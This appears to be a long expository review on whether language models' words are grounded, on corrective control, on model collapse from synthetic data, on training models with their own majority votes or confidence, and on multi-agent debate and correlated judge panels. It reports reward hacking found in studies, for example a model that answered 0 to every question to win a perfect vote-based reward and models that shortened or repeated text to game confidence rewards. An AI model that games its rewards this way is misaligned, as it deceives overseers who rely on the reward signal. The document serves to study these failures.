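The cells meet the condition of a causal link because edges make them fire, so their firing carries information about edges. Smoke carries information about fire in the same way, but it isn't a statement about fire. The cells also meet the other condition, a history of selection, because animals have them as a result of edge detection helping their ancestors find their way around. Their function is therefore to indicate edges, and they can fail at it. In the Kanizsa triangle illusion, people see the sides of a triangle that isn't there, and the cells may fire as if there were an edge, which is an error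 given their function.

A language model is causally linked to the world through the people who wrote its training text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this indirectness is no obstacle, since most people can talk about enriched uranium without ever having been near it. Fine-tuning can provide the history of selection. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the one with fewer falsehoods. Training then strengthens the internal states that led to the preferred answers. If one of these states helped because it carried information about which cities are capitals, training kept it for that reason, and its function is to track a fact about the world.

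They argue more cautiously that learning to predict text could be enough in a narrow domain. Researchers trained a model on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it developed an internal record of the board. When the researchers altered this record, the model's moves changed accordingly. But Othello is an easy case because the list of moves determines the position, whereas last year's weather reports don't determine whether it is raining now.

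The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod found it odd that a minor finishing step such as fine-tuning could make the difference between meaning something and meaning nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that how good a model's output is and whether it means anything are separate questions. They illustrate this with two models that have the same parameters, one through training and the other by sheer chance. On their account, only the trained model has grounded states. But the two would respond to any prompt in the same way, mistakes included, so knowing which one is grounded doesn't help someone decide whether to believe an answer.

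### Cojocariu's objection

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, argues that this kind of theory works for animals but not for language models. (The journal issue is dated 2023, but the article cites work from February 2026.) A frog that snaps at shadows instead of flies goes hungry, so natural selection favors frogs whose detectors track flies. Training, however, selects a model for producing text that human judges find suitable. The judges are in touch with the world, but on Cojocariu's view the model has contact with it only through them.

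He also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. When the fly leaves, the frog's detector stops firing. Real fires are among the remote causes of a model's parameters, because people saw them and wrote about them, but lighting or putting out a fire today changes nothing in the model. He imagines settlers taking an Earth-trained model to Mars. Their use of "outside" soon changes, because going outside without a suit would kill them. The model keeps generating advice to step outside for fresh air until somebody trains it on text from Mars.

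His argument about the judges is weaker than the comparison with frogs suggests. If the judges look up every claim, false answers lose because of the facts, even though a person delivers the verdict. The Mars example is more convincing, but it mainly shows that the model is out of date. A letter from a doctor on Earth recommending fresh air would be just as dangerous to the settlers, and nobody would call the letter meaningless. The settlers could also give the model this information without retraining it, by describing the conditions on Mars in the prompt.

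Cojocariu thinks that writing about an experience preserves its public structure but leaves out what it was like for the writer. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) report a related experiment in *The Grounding Gap*. They gave 21 language models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties or associations of each, as psychologists had earlier asked people. Another model sorted the responses into four categories: the senses and movement, emotions and other inner states, social life, and mere verbal association. They then tested whether models and people used each category for the same words. The best model's average correlation with people was 0.38 out of a possible 1. They estimated that two groups of people would reach about 0.97.

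The models gave more verbal associations than people did and mentioned inner states less. But when the researchers asked the models to rate nouns directly on scales for such qualities, the best model came within about 0.1 of the human level. So the models had learned much of this information from text and other training data, but when answering freely they did not use it as people do. The experiment compared habits of association, and a model's habits could differ from people's even if it had the facts right.

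### Meaning something and being able to correct it

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, accepts for the sake of argument that a model's words have meaning and reference. A laboratory might produce the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" using a calibrated instrument, whose logs, reference standards and later uses can expose an error. A text-only model might produce the same sentence because numbers like that are common in laboratory reports. The sentence means the same in both cases. If the sample had contained 5 mg, the instrument would probably have given a different figure, but with the same prompt, the difference would not have affected the model's output.

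Reynolds calls an output answerable to a fact to the extent that a mismatch between the two can affect what the system produces, or whether people accept the output or later withdraw it. Corrective control is a stronger condition, which a system meets if it can detect and repair a new error through a live route to the facts. The system includes the model and any records, tools, sensors and reviewers in use with it. A chatbot may therefore have corrective control over a sum that it checks with a calculator but none over the date of a meeting.

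A text-only model can inherit answerability to the world from its training text. Chemists have corrected their tables against measurements for generations, and the training text includes those tables, so a model can be very reliable about the density of lead. But the inheritance is only as good as the corrections made to the text. Propagandists also revise their work, but to persuade an audience, and a model trained on propaganda inherits the results of those revisions too. After training, a new discrepancy between the model's output and the world cannot change that output unless someone adds a live route from the world to the model.

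Reynolds lists five things that such a route needs. In the laboratory they might look like this:

| Requirement | Example in the laboratory | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The relevant fact reaches the system | The instrument analyses today's sample | A clerk copies yesterday's figure |
| The system can register a mismatch | Staff also test a standard with a known amount of lead | There is no standard to compare with |
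| The check does not repeat the original error | A different laboratory prepared the standard | Staff prepared it on the same faulty balance |
| The mismatch shows what to change | The log shows that readings rose after a new part went in | An alarm sounds but gives no clue to the cause |
| Somebody or something acts in time | Staff recalibrate the instrument and withdraw the report | Everyone ignores the alarm |

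All five must be present along one connected path, because even an excellent standard does nothing for an instrument that nobody tests against it.

The theory predicts which additions should help a model, and with which tasks. A document search should help with recent events that somebody has written about, but not with a quantity that nobody has measured. Comparing several answers from the same model should make its output more consistent. A camera should help it more with recognising objects than with measuring them accurately. Reynolds notes that it would count against the theory if each addition improved performance on every kind of task.

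Training with a verifier can, for example, use a program to test a model's code and reward the code that passes. The training process then has corrective control over whatever the tests cover, but only until training ends. In Reynolds's example, a model that learned arithmetic against a checker cannot determine whether today's figure is right.

The distinction also lets us set aside part of the dispute about meaning. Luke refers to Peano but is wrong about him, and his logic teacher can correct him without first settling how names refer. Even if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right that models have referential grounding, models may still be unable to catch their own errors. A model with a working connection to a laboratory instrument could report the lead content accurately even if Harnad is right that models lack such grounding.

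### When models write the text

The inherited connection also depends on who wrote the text. Human writing is an anchor for a model in training because agreement among the model's own answers cannot change the text. But developers increasingly add model-written text, which is cheaper to obtain and can protect people's privacy.

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported that models trained repeatedly on unfiltered output from earlier models undergo what researchers call model collapse. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result as output that drifts away from the original data and loses variety. This can happen without a reward, unlike the collapse that can occur when developers reward a model for matching its own majority answer.

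A simple example shows how variety disappears. Suppose each new model learns only from 100 sentences drawn at random from the previous model's output, and one in a hundred of the first model's sentences is about a rare disease. The chance that none of the 100 sentences drawn from the first model mentions the disease is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, the second model can't learn about the disease, and neither can any later model.

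Errors build up as well. Suppose a simple model estimates an average from 100 real measurements. Its successor estimates the average from 100 artificial measurements scattered around the first estimate, and so on. Each generation adds a new sampling error. If *v* is the variance of the first estimate, meaning its expected squared error, the variance after *k* generations is *kv*. After 40 generations, a typical error is about 6.3 (√40) times as large as at the start.

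Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that this kind of collapse depends on throwing the old data away. If each generation keeps all the earlier data, including the original human data, and adds its own, the errors remain bounded. In the example, the newest batch is only 1/*k* of the data at generation *k*, so its random error enters the estimate divided by *k*, and the variance is

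*v* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*k*²)

This does not exceed about 1.65*v* however many generations follow, so a typical error is at most 1.28 times its original size. The rare disease cannot vanish from the data either.

Keeping the data limits the damage but adds no new information about the world, and the estimate from the first 100 measurements remains the best of the series. Real models are also easier to damage than averages. Yi and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues that even a small proportion of synthetic data can harm performance. They also cite other work in which performance declined without enough fresh human data.

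However, developers rarely use synthetic data unfiltered, and Yi and colleagues studied the effect of filtering. In their design, a model generates data, a verifier accepts or rejects each item, and the model retrains on the accepted items. The verifier may be a person or a better model, and it may be wrong. In the mathematical version, the verifier has its own estimate of the truth and accepts items that are close enough to what that estimate predicts.

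For example, suppose that samples from a well contain 2.0 mg of lead on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 mg. The verifier puts the average at 2.1 and accepts any figure from 1.4 to 2.8. If a model's estimate is 2.6, many of the figures it generates are above 2.8 and very few are below 1.4, so the filter removes mostly high ones and the next estimate is lower. With so many samples that chance plays no part, two models would develop as follows:

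| Round of retraining | Model that starts at 2.60 | Model that starts at 2.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.60 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 2.05 |
| 2 | 2.21 | 2.08 |
| 3 | 2.16 | 2.09 |
| Long run | 2.10 | 2.10 |

The poor model improves a lot, while the model that was exactly right gets worse. Yi and colleagues proved the general result for linear regression, a standard method of fitting a line to data. Filtering can help at first, but in the long run the model's estimate moves to the verifier's. A stricter verifier only changes how fast this happens.

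They also tested the idea on a program that generates images of handwritten digits, training it on only 500 real images and then retraining it for 40 rounds on its own output. Without a filter, the digits degraded badly and lost their variety, but with one they became sharp and looked comparable to those from a program trained on all 60,000 images in the collection. Yi and colleagues attribute the improvement to information from the verifier. They report that their experiments fine-tuning a small language model to summarise news articles also fit the theory, including its prediction that early gains level off and may reverse if the verifier is imperfect.

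A verifier can therefore replace some of the human text that a model would otherwise need, but the model then depends on the verifier's information. If the verifier learned a false melting point from the same web pages as the model, it will accept sentences that repeat the mistake and may reject ones that correct it.

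## What happens when a model is trained on its own agreement

A verifier that learned a false melting point from the same web pages as the model may still be right about other facts that the model gets wrong. Some developers use no verifier and reward a model for agreeing with itself. This is the most direct test of agreement without an anchor, because the only standard is the model's own most common answer, and training can change that answer. Internal Coherence Maximization also worked without correct labels, but its model stayed the same throughout the search, whereas here the model is updated after each vote among its answers.

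### How a vote becomes a reward

*TTRL* (2025) introduced the best-known version of the majority-vote reward. For each question, training goes through these steps:

1. The model writes many solutions, for example 64.
2. Software extracts the final answer from each solution and counts the answers.
3. The most common answer becomes the label, even if only a small minority of the solutions gave it.
4. A solution earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it does not.
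5. The software compares each reward with the average for that question, then makes above-average solutions more likely and the rest less likely.

Suppose eight solutions give 42 five times and 41 three times. The rewards have a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.484. The usual method subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so each solution that answers 42 gets a score of +0.77 and each that answers 41 gets −1.29. If all eight solutions agree, every score is zero and the model learns nothing more from that question.

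### Why the leading answer takes over

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out how far this process can go. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They assume that training maximises

average reward − β × (distance from the model's earlier behaviour)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to what it did before. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best trade-off has a simple form. It multiplies the probability of each solution by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Solutions with the majority answer have a reward of 1, and all others have a reward of 0. If the majority answer starts with probability *p*, it can therefore rise to

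*p*·e^(1/β) / (*p*·e^(1/β) + 1 − *p*)

Suppose that β is 1 and that a model gives the wrong answer, 42, 40% of the time and the right one, 41, 35% of the time. Applying the formula three times gives:

| Full updates | 42 (wrong) | 41 (right) | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% |

The right answer started only five points behind. If it had started five points ahead, the same arithmetic would have raised it to 93%, because the formula doesn't depend on which answer is true.

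He and colleagues call this effect sharpening. They prove that the majority answer's probability approaches 1, and that the combined probability of all other answers is eventually multiplied by about e^(−1/β) each round. The proof assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update makes it more likely. The first assumption is reasonable with enough samples, but it can fail when the leading answers have similar probabilities. In the example, the right answer, 41, would get more votes than 42 about 30% of the time with 64 samples. If that happened in the first round, a full update would put 41 ahead by 59% to 25%.

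Real training is slower because it takes one small step per round. He and colleagues say this leaves the probability between its old value and the formula's value. A probability that keeps rising could still level off below 1, so the theorem's rate is best read as describing full updates.

The derivation also measures distance from the model at the start of each round. If training measured it from the original model instead, 42 could never get past 64% in the example. This would offer little protection in practice, because developers often choose a very small β. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), for example, sets β to 0.005, which makes the multiplier e^200.

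### Early gains, then collapse

To test the theory, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 maths problems. One run used majority-vote rewards and another used the true answers. On three sets of American contest problems, the majority-vote run at first matched or beat the other. Then its accuracy fell while its agreement with itself kept rising. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports that in one such run the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps (adjustments of the parameters).

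The researchers varied four training settings, including the number of samples and the value of β, and nearly every combination eventually failed. With the most stable settings they found, training collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the problems.

They also tried rewards based on a model's confidence in its own words, which need no vote. These failed in different ways. One reward multiplied the probabilities of all tokens in a solution. Every extra token lowers that product, so the model learned to write very short solutions. Two others averaged the model's uncertainty over the tokens, and the model learned to repeat itself, since repeated text is easy to predict. A fourth, self-certainty, measures how far the model's predictions are from treating every token as equally likely. It lasted about as well as majority voting in that comparison. But *Learning to Reason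 with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports two runs in which average self-certainty rose while accuracy on held-out problems fell to zero.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trace the collapse under majority voting to wrong majority labels, each of which made the next vote more likely to be wrong. They compared training on true labels, on majority labels, and on majority labels with the wrong ones removed. Removing the wrong labels kept training stable. With them left in, label accuracy fell steadily before the model's performance dropped sharply.

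This kind of training can correct a mistake, but it can also introduce one. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained the same small model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding confidence instead of votes. In 22 of the runs, training made the model surer of its preferred answer without changing whether that answer was right. In the other three, the preferred answer went from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

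An average score can hide this. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 30% of the time. If training brings one to 100% and the other to zero, average accuracy rises from 30% to 50%, but the model has lost a problem it could sometimes solve. According to Gupta and Joshi, *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that three models lost 21.6% of problems and newly learned only 0.7%, while their average accuracy held steady or rose.

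How soon a model collapses depends heavily on its prior. In He and colleagues' tests, a basic version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model, collapsed by step 40, while a Qwen model that had already learned from worked solutions kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. Across seven models, those that trained longest on their own votes before collapsing also gained most from ordinary training on true answers. The researchers suggest using the time to collapse as an efficient test of whether a model is worth training. They say the test needs no true answers, although they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of rewards match those that true answers would give.

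### Answering 0 to every question

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained several models on mathematics and science. Only models with extra training in mathematics gained from majority voting. Qwen2.5-3B, which had no such training, improved on science questions at first but collapsed after about 500 steps.

By step 846 the model was giving 0 as its final answer to every question. Since all its solutions agreed, each earned the full reward. Rahman and colleagues print two of them, both ending with 0. The working for a problem about a sucrose solution contains the correct answer, 68.4 grams, and the working for one about a moment of inertia contains the correct expression.

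Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could game a majority vote by answering 0 to every maths problem. A validity condition closes the same loophole in distributed consensus.

The sharpening theorem does not predict this outcome. It treats each question separately and assumes that the initial majority answer stays in the lead, but 0 is very unlikely to have been the leading answer to most of these questions at the start. The model uses one set of parameters for all the questions, so every question reinforces a habit that earns a reward on all of them. An engineer who watched only the reward would have seen a perfect score.

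### Why wrong votes can still teach

The case for majority voting begins with *TTRL*, which trains a model on a test's questions without the answers, then scores it on the same questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extra mathematical training, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a hard contest for American school students, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

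Some of this improvement may come from memorization. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which the same model saw the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The first model's training text probably included many of the problems. Even random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, while rewards based on true answers raised it by 29.1. Its gains on these tests are therefore weak evidence that the votes taught it anything.

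But sharpening alone cannot explain the MATH-500 result, as Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Before training, the majority answer among 64 samples was right on 66.4% of the problems. A model that learned only to give its initial majority answer to every problem would score the same, but the trained model scored 83.4%.

Wrong labels can also produce mostly correct rewards. Suppose the answer to a problem is 81, but five of a model's 64 solutions give 42 and the other 59 each give a different wrong number. The vote makes 42 the label, which wrongly rewards five solutions but correctly gives the other 59 nothing, so 92% of the rewards are correct. *TR-ICRL* (2026) calls this a "lucky reward". In its AIME 2024 tests, which gave a model the rewards as messages in its prompt, 16.56% of the majority labels were correct but 71.71% of the rewards were. In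 *TTRL*, according to Gupta and Joshi, 37% of the labels and 92% of the rewards were correct at the start of training.

These percentages overstate how good the rewards are. The scores within a group add up to zero, so the five solutions that give 42 get as much encouragement in total as the other 59 get discouragement. The share of correct rewards also falls as more of the model's solutions agree on 42. Once 60 of the 64 do, at most four rewards are correct.

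Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, argue that this pull towards consistent answers limits what voting can achieve. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, where its initial accuracy was 7.5%. Training on its majority-vote answers raised accuracy to 22.1%, but accuracy levelled off soon after the model's agreement with itself reached a ceiling. Training on the true answers raised it to 62.7%, which is an upper limit because the model was learning the answers to the test.

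Wilson and colleagues offer a better explanation of why voting works at first. Training software adds up the changes computed from a whole batch of questions and applies the total to the model's shared parameters. In their measurements, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. They estimate that an update based on the votes still made correct answers more likely on 82% of 76 questions where the majority was wrong.

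Errors from wrong labels can cancel, as independent clock errors do. Suppose a batch has 256 questions, and each true label pushes the parameters a distance of 1. Most of each push is specific to its question, but a part of length 0.15, about what Wilson and colleagues measured, goes in a direction that all the questions share. The shared parts add up to 256 × 0.15, or about 38. If 77 of the labels are wrong and each adds an error of length 1 in a random direction, the errors total only about √77, or 9. If the errors all point the same way, they total 77, which exceeds the useful push of about 38.

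To test this idea, the researchers took rewards based on true answers and flipped some of them. In one version they chose the flips at random. In the other they followed a rule, which turned the longest correct solutions and the shortest incorrect ones into errors. They then compared the direction of the resulting update with the direction under true rewards, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite:

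| Rewards flipped | At random | By length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The proportion of errors mattered much less than whether they shared a pattern. Majority voting scored 1, within the margin of error, on all five models tested, so its mistakes behaved like random ones. (Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.)

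This result comes from short training runs, of about 20 steps, on one model, Qwen3-4B-Base. The accuracy of the model's majority answer on MATH-500 rose from 74.7% to 77.2% when it was trained on its own majority votes, and to 84.5% when it was trained on true answers. The gap was much smaller for single attempts, which improved by 23.7 and 26.2 points respectively. Training on votes had mainly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would have reached by voting. The errors of successive steps were also starting to add up slightly faster than random errors would.

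Wilson and colleagues explain the early gains that He and colleagues saw, but their experiment stopped long before the point where He and colleagues' runs collapsed. They expect voting to fail where questions share an error, such as a common misconception. A habit of answering 0 is an extreme case because it pushes the parameters the same way on every question.

They also expect trouble when training repeats the same questions until errors accumulate, but other evidence supports this less well. He and colleagues trained their small model for 600 steps on sets of different sizes. The model collapsed when trained on sets of 512 or more problems, but not on sets of 32 or 128. They also trained it on 32 problems chosen because almost every initial majority was wrong. The model soon agreed on wrong answers to nearly all of them, but its scores on two contests still improved. They attribute this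 to a small set changing the model too little to damage its general ability. That would make voting fairly safe for a short test like AIME, but of little use for building a much more capable model.

Better-designed internal rewards can do more. Lu and colleagues reward a solution only if the model is more confident in it than in at least three quarters of its rivals, comparing solutions at several levels, from the most confident tokens to the least. After this training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 39.2% on twelve tests, compared with 36.1% after training on true answers. Qwen3-1.7B also did better with this method than with true answers (45.3% to 43.8%), while a Llama model did slightly worse (26.2% to 27.6%). Zhang and colleagues reward solutions whose intermediate steps point consistently to their own final answer. On MATH-500, a Llama model trained this way came within 0.6 points of one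 trained on true answers. These results show that a reward with no outside check can compete with true answers over an ordinary training run, but not whether it could do so over a much longer one.

### How much outside checking is enough

Freezing the votes would stop them from drifting. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as those from the model in training, but delivered far less of the useful update. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar test with self-certainty. The model learned to exploit a frozen measure of its confidence by about step 100, but did not learn to exploit a measure that changed with it during the 150-step run. A frozen vote is an anchor, but it contains no information about the world that the original model lacked.

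He and colleagues had more success when a model checked its solutions instead of counting them. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic. The model judged its own attempts, and around step 200 it began to exploit its own mistakes as a judge. Its judgements then recovered, and its accuracy kept rising. The smaller of two basic models succeeded with only one of two wordings of the checking instructions, so this method also depends on what the model can already do.

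Chen and colleagues use the vote to choose an answer, but reward it only if software finds a proof that it is correct. The model writes eight solutions to a problem. Other software translates the problem and the most common answer into the formal language of Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, and then looks for a proof. If Lean accepts one, the solutions with that answer earn a reward.

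If the software finds no proof, the answer may be wrong, or the software may have failed to prove a correct one. The method then slightly penalizes the majority answer and compares the remaining solutions with one another, which in effect encourages the second most popular answer. For example, if five solutions give 42, two give 41 and one gives 40, the rewards are about −0.002 for each 42, +0.108 for each 41 and −0.204 for the 40.

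Chen and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 maths problems and averaged their scores, in per cent, over nine tests:

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |
| Vote with proof check | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| Vote alone | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Proof check, then the vote if it fails | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |

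With the proof check, all three models did about as well as with true answers. Chen and colleagues take the last row as evidence that rewarding an unproved majority is especially harmful. But by their own formula, that reward is identical to the vote alone, because solutions with the majority answer earn 1 whether or not the proof succeeds. The gaps between the last two rows must therefore come from chance or a difference in set-up, and they reach seven points, more than the proof check gained over voting on any model. The pattern across three models is encouraging, but repeated runs are needed to show how large the benefit is.

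The proof check is also imperfect, because Lean can confirm that a proof is valid but not that the translation matches the original problem. Of the answers that the whole system accepted, 84.5% were correct. The system saves the work of writing answer keys. It needs only one proof attempt for each group of eight solutions, but it still checks every problem in every round.

A much weaker check can help if the software uses it cautiously. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Ruotong Liao and colleagues in which only 25% to 39% of the solutions approved by a checking tool were correct. Giving approved solutions more weight in the vote beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and test, but discarding every solution the tool rejected made the results worse.

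Wang and colleagues reduced the number of checks by obtaining true answers for only 20% of problems and using votes for the rest. They prevented collapse by choosing the problems where a true answer would most change the solutions' scores, measured as the distance between the list of scores with the true answer and the list without it. Choosing the problems at random did not prevent collapse.

For example, suppose five of eight solutions give the same wrong answer. If the other three are right, the distance is 5.7. If they are wrong too, it is only 2.8, because a true answer would remove the false rewards but there would be no correct solution to reward. If the majority is right instead, the distance is zero and the money spent on a true answer is wasted. A true answer is therefore worth most on problems the model can already solve sometimes.

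Calculating this distance requires the true answer, so Wang and colleagues built a practical version called CARE. It trains two small networks to predict from a model's solutions whether the majority is right and, if not, how much a true answer would change the scores. CARE keeps the majority votes predicted to be right, obtains true answers for the problems where they should help most, and drops the rest from that round. With a 20% budget for true answers, CARE consistently beat majority voting on mathematics and logic and came much closer to the results of training on all the true answers. The two networks learn from the true answers already obtained, so even the decision about which votes to trust depends on outside information.

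## Whether agreement between models, or with users, improves answers

CARE used true answers to learn which votes to trust. Another approach, multi-agent debate, leaves the models' parameters unchanged. Several models, often copies of the same one, answer a question separately, read one another's answers and reasoning, and answer again. After a few rounds, a majority vote decides the final answer.

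### Why discussion alone may add nothing

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tried to separate the benefit of discussion from the benefit of voting. They represent a model's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The chance that the model gives an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the model adds 1 to an answer's weight for every model that gave it, including itself.

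Suppose five copies of a model each start with a weight of 6 on the right answer, 41, and 4 on the wrong one, 42, so each has a 60% chance of answering 41. If three of them do, every copy's weights become 9 and 6, and the chance stays at 60%. Other splits change it:

| Copies that answer 41 | How often this happens | Chance of 41 in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 40% |
| 1 | 8% | 47% |
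| 2 | 23% | 53% |
| 3 | 35% | 60% |
| 4 | 26% | 67% |
| 5 | 8% | 73% |

The last column averages exactly 60% when weighted by how often each split happens. Choi and colleagues prove more generally that if a model's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the models it hears, its expected belief in the next round equals its current belief, which makes the process a martingale. Some debates correct a model and others mislead it, but the two effects balance on average.

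Voting does help in this example. Before any discussion, the majority of the five copies is right 68.3% of the time, because several independent answers are more reliable than one. After one round of discussion, this falls to 67.5%, because the same set of answers has now influenced all five copies.

To test the theory, Choi and colleagues ran five copies of each of two small models on seven benchmarks. The average accuracies were:

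| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Debate gave better results than a plain vote on some benchmarks. On common-sense questions, for instance, Qwen scored 85.7% after two rounds of debate, against 83.0% with a plain vote. On simple arithmetic, a vote among copies of Qwen was right 99% of the time without discussion and 67% after five rounds. A single copy scored 81%, so debate seems to have made the answers substantially worse here, which is hard to reconcile with a process that is neutral on average.

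The researchers also tried to steer the debate toward correct answers. Freezing a copy's answer as soon as it was right raised Qwen's five-round average to 82.9%, but this requires knowing the right answer. They then used the majority's answer as a substitute. In one version, a copy kept any answer that matched the majority, and in another, it adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. These versions averaged 75.2% and 75.8%, better than ordinary debate but below a plain vote.

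### What can make a debate worthwhile

The theorem assumes that the models count every answer equally and make no other use of what they read. Later work changes these assumptions or improves the answers the debate starts from.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, took ten answers from a model and started the debate with five that differed as much as possible. With Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the share of debates with at least one right opening answer from 74% to 90%. The later rounds are still neutral on average, but they start from a better set of answers. The selection also discards information about how common each answer was. If seven of the ten answers are 41, most of those seven drop out. This may be why varied openings did worse than plain voting on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with both models tested, though they did better on most of the other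 benchmarks.

Zhu and colleagues also trained models to attach a confidence score to each answer and to take account of one another's scores. They prove that if more confident answers are more often right, the expected belief in the right answer rises. If each right answer counts double in the five-copy example, three right answers add 6 and two wrong ones add 2, so the chance of answering 41 rises from 60% to 12/18, or 67%.

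With both changes, Llama scored 35.2% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, compared with 29.0% for a plain vote. But a control version that learned to pick the best answer without confidence scores reached 35.0%, so almost none of the gain came from confidence. Confidence scores helped Qwen more on school maths, where it scored 93.2% with them and 89.3% without. Both versions learned from true answers, so the improvement did not come from discussion alone.

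*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds to the theory that models can judge the arguments they read, which a simple count of answers leaves out. If a model's own criticism favours the right answer more strongly than its current belief does, its belief in that answer rises on average, though by less in each round. But the models' answers also become more alike, which makes the final vote less useful. This would explain why debates often improve for a round or two and then get worse.

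To improve a model's criticism in debate, Liu and colleagues gave it pairs of its own solutions, such as one with its most common answer and one with its second most common, and rewarded it if it then gave the correct answer. After ordinary training on true answers, a round of debate lowered Qwen3-8B-Base's average accuracy on four sets of maths problems from 54.2% to 53.6%. After the new training, a round of debate raised it from 56.7% to 61.6%.

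One good opening answer may be enough for debate to help if the other models can recognise it. For example, four models might guess at a sum while the fifth shows working that they can follow. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 theorem by Hu and colleagues in which debate beats the initial vote under conditions like these. In the paper's own system, one model answers alone and consults another only when its confidence in its answer is low, which used about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single model. The paper's proof that consulting helps assumes that seeing a right answer makes the first model more accurate, so it can't show that models recognise right answers.

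There is some experimental evidence that models improve their answers after reading other models' replies. Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Parrots*, asked ten models questions about computer-generated pictures, using the program that generated the pictures to calculate the correct answers. Each model then read three other models' replies and answered again. The models corrected between 9 and 35 percentage points more of their wrong answers than when they were simply asked for a final answer. The rate of abandoning right answers was more than ten percentage points higher for only one of the ten.

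The researchers also replaced the real replies with one invented reply, repeated three times. When that reply was wrong, all ten models gave up right answers more often than they had after reading real replies. Three copies of a reply contain no more evidence than one, but nobody had told the models that the copies had a single source.

### Nine judges with two effective votes

Developers often ask a panel of models to grade answers, hoping that models from different companies make different mistakes. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task had 1,000 pairs of sentences, and each model had to say whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people.

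Kohli took the definition of an effective vote from survey statistics. Suppose *k* judges each have the same variance in their errors, and *r* is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. The variance of the panel's average error is then

(variance of one judge) × [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*] / *k*

With *n* independent judges, it would be the variance of one judge divided by *n*. Setting the two equal gives

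*n* = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

Nine judges count as nine independent votes if their average correlation, *r*, is 0, and as one vote if *r* is 1. Kohli measured an *r* of 0.391, so the nine judges counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. At that correlation, a hundred judges would count as about 2.5 votes, and no panel of any size could count as more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case. On 29 of those 51 pairs, they all gave the same wrong label. About half of the mistakes on the 51 pairs came from overusing the label "contradiction." When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

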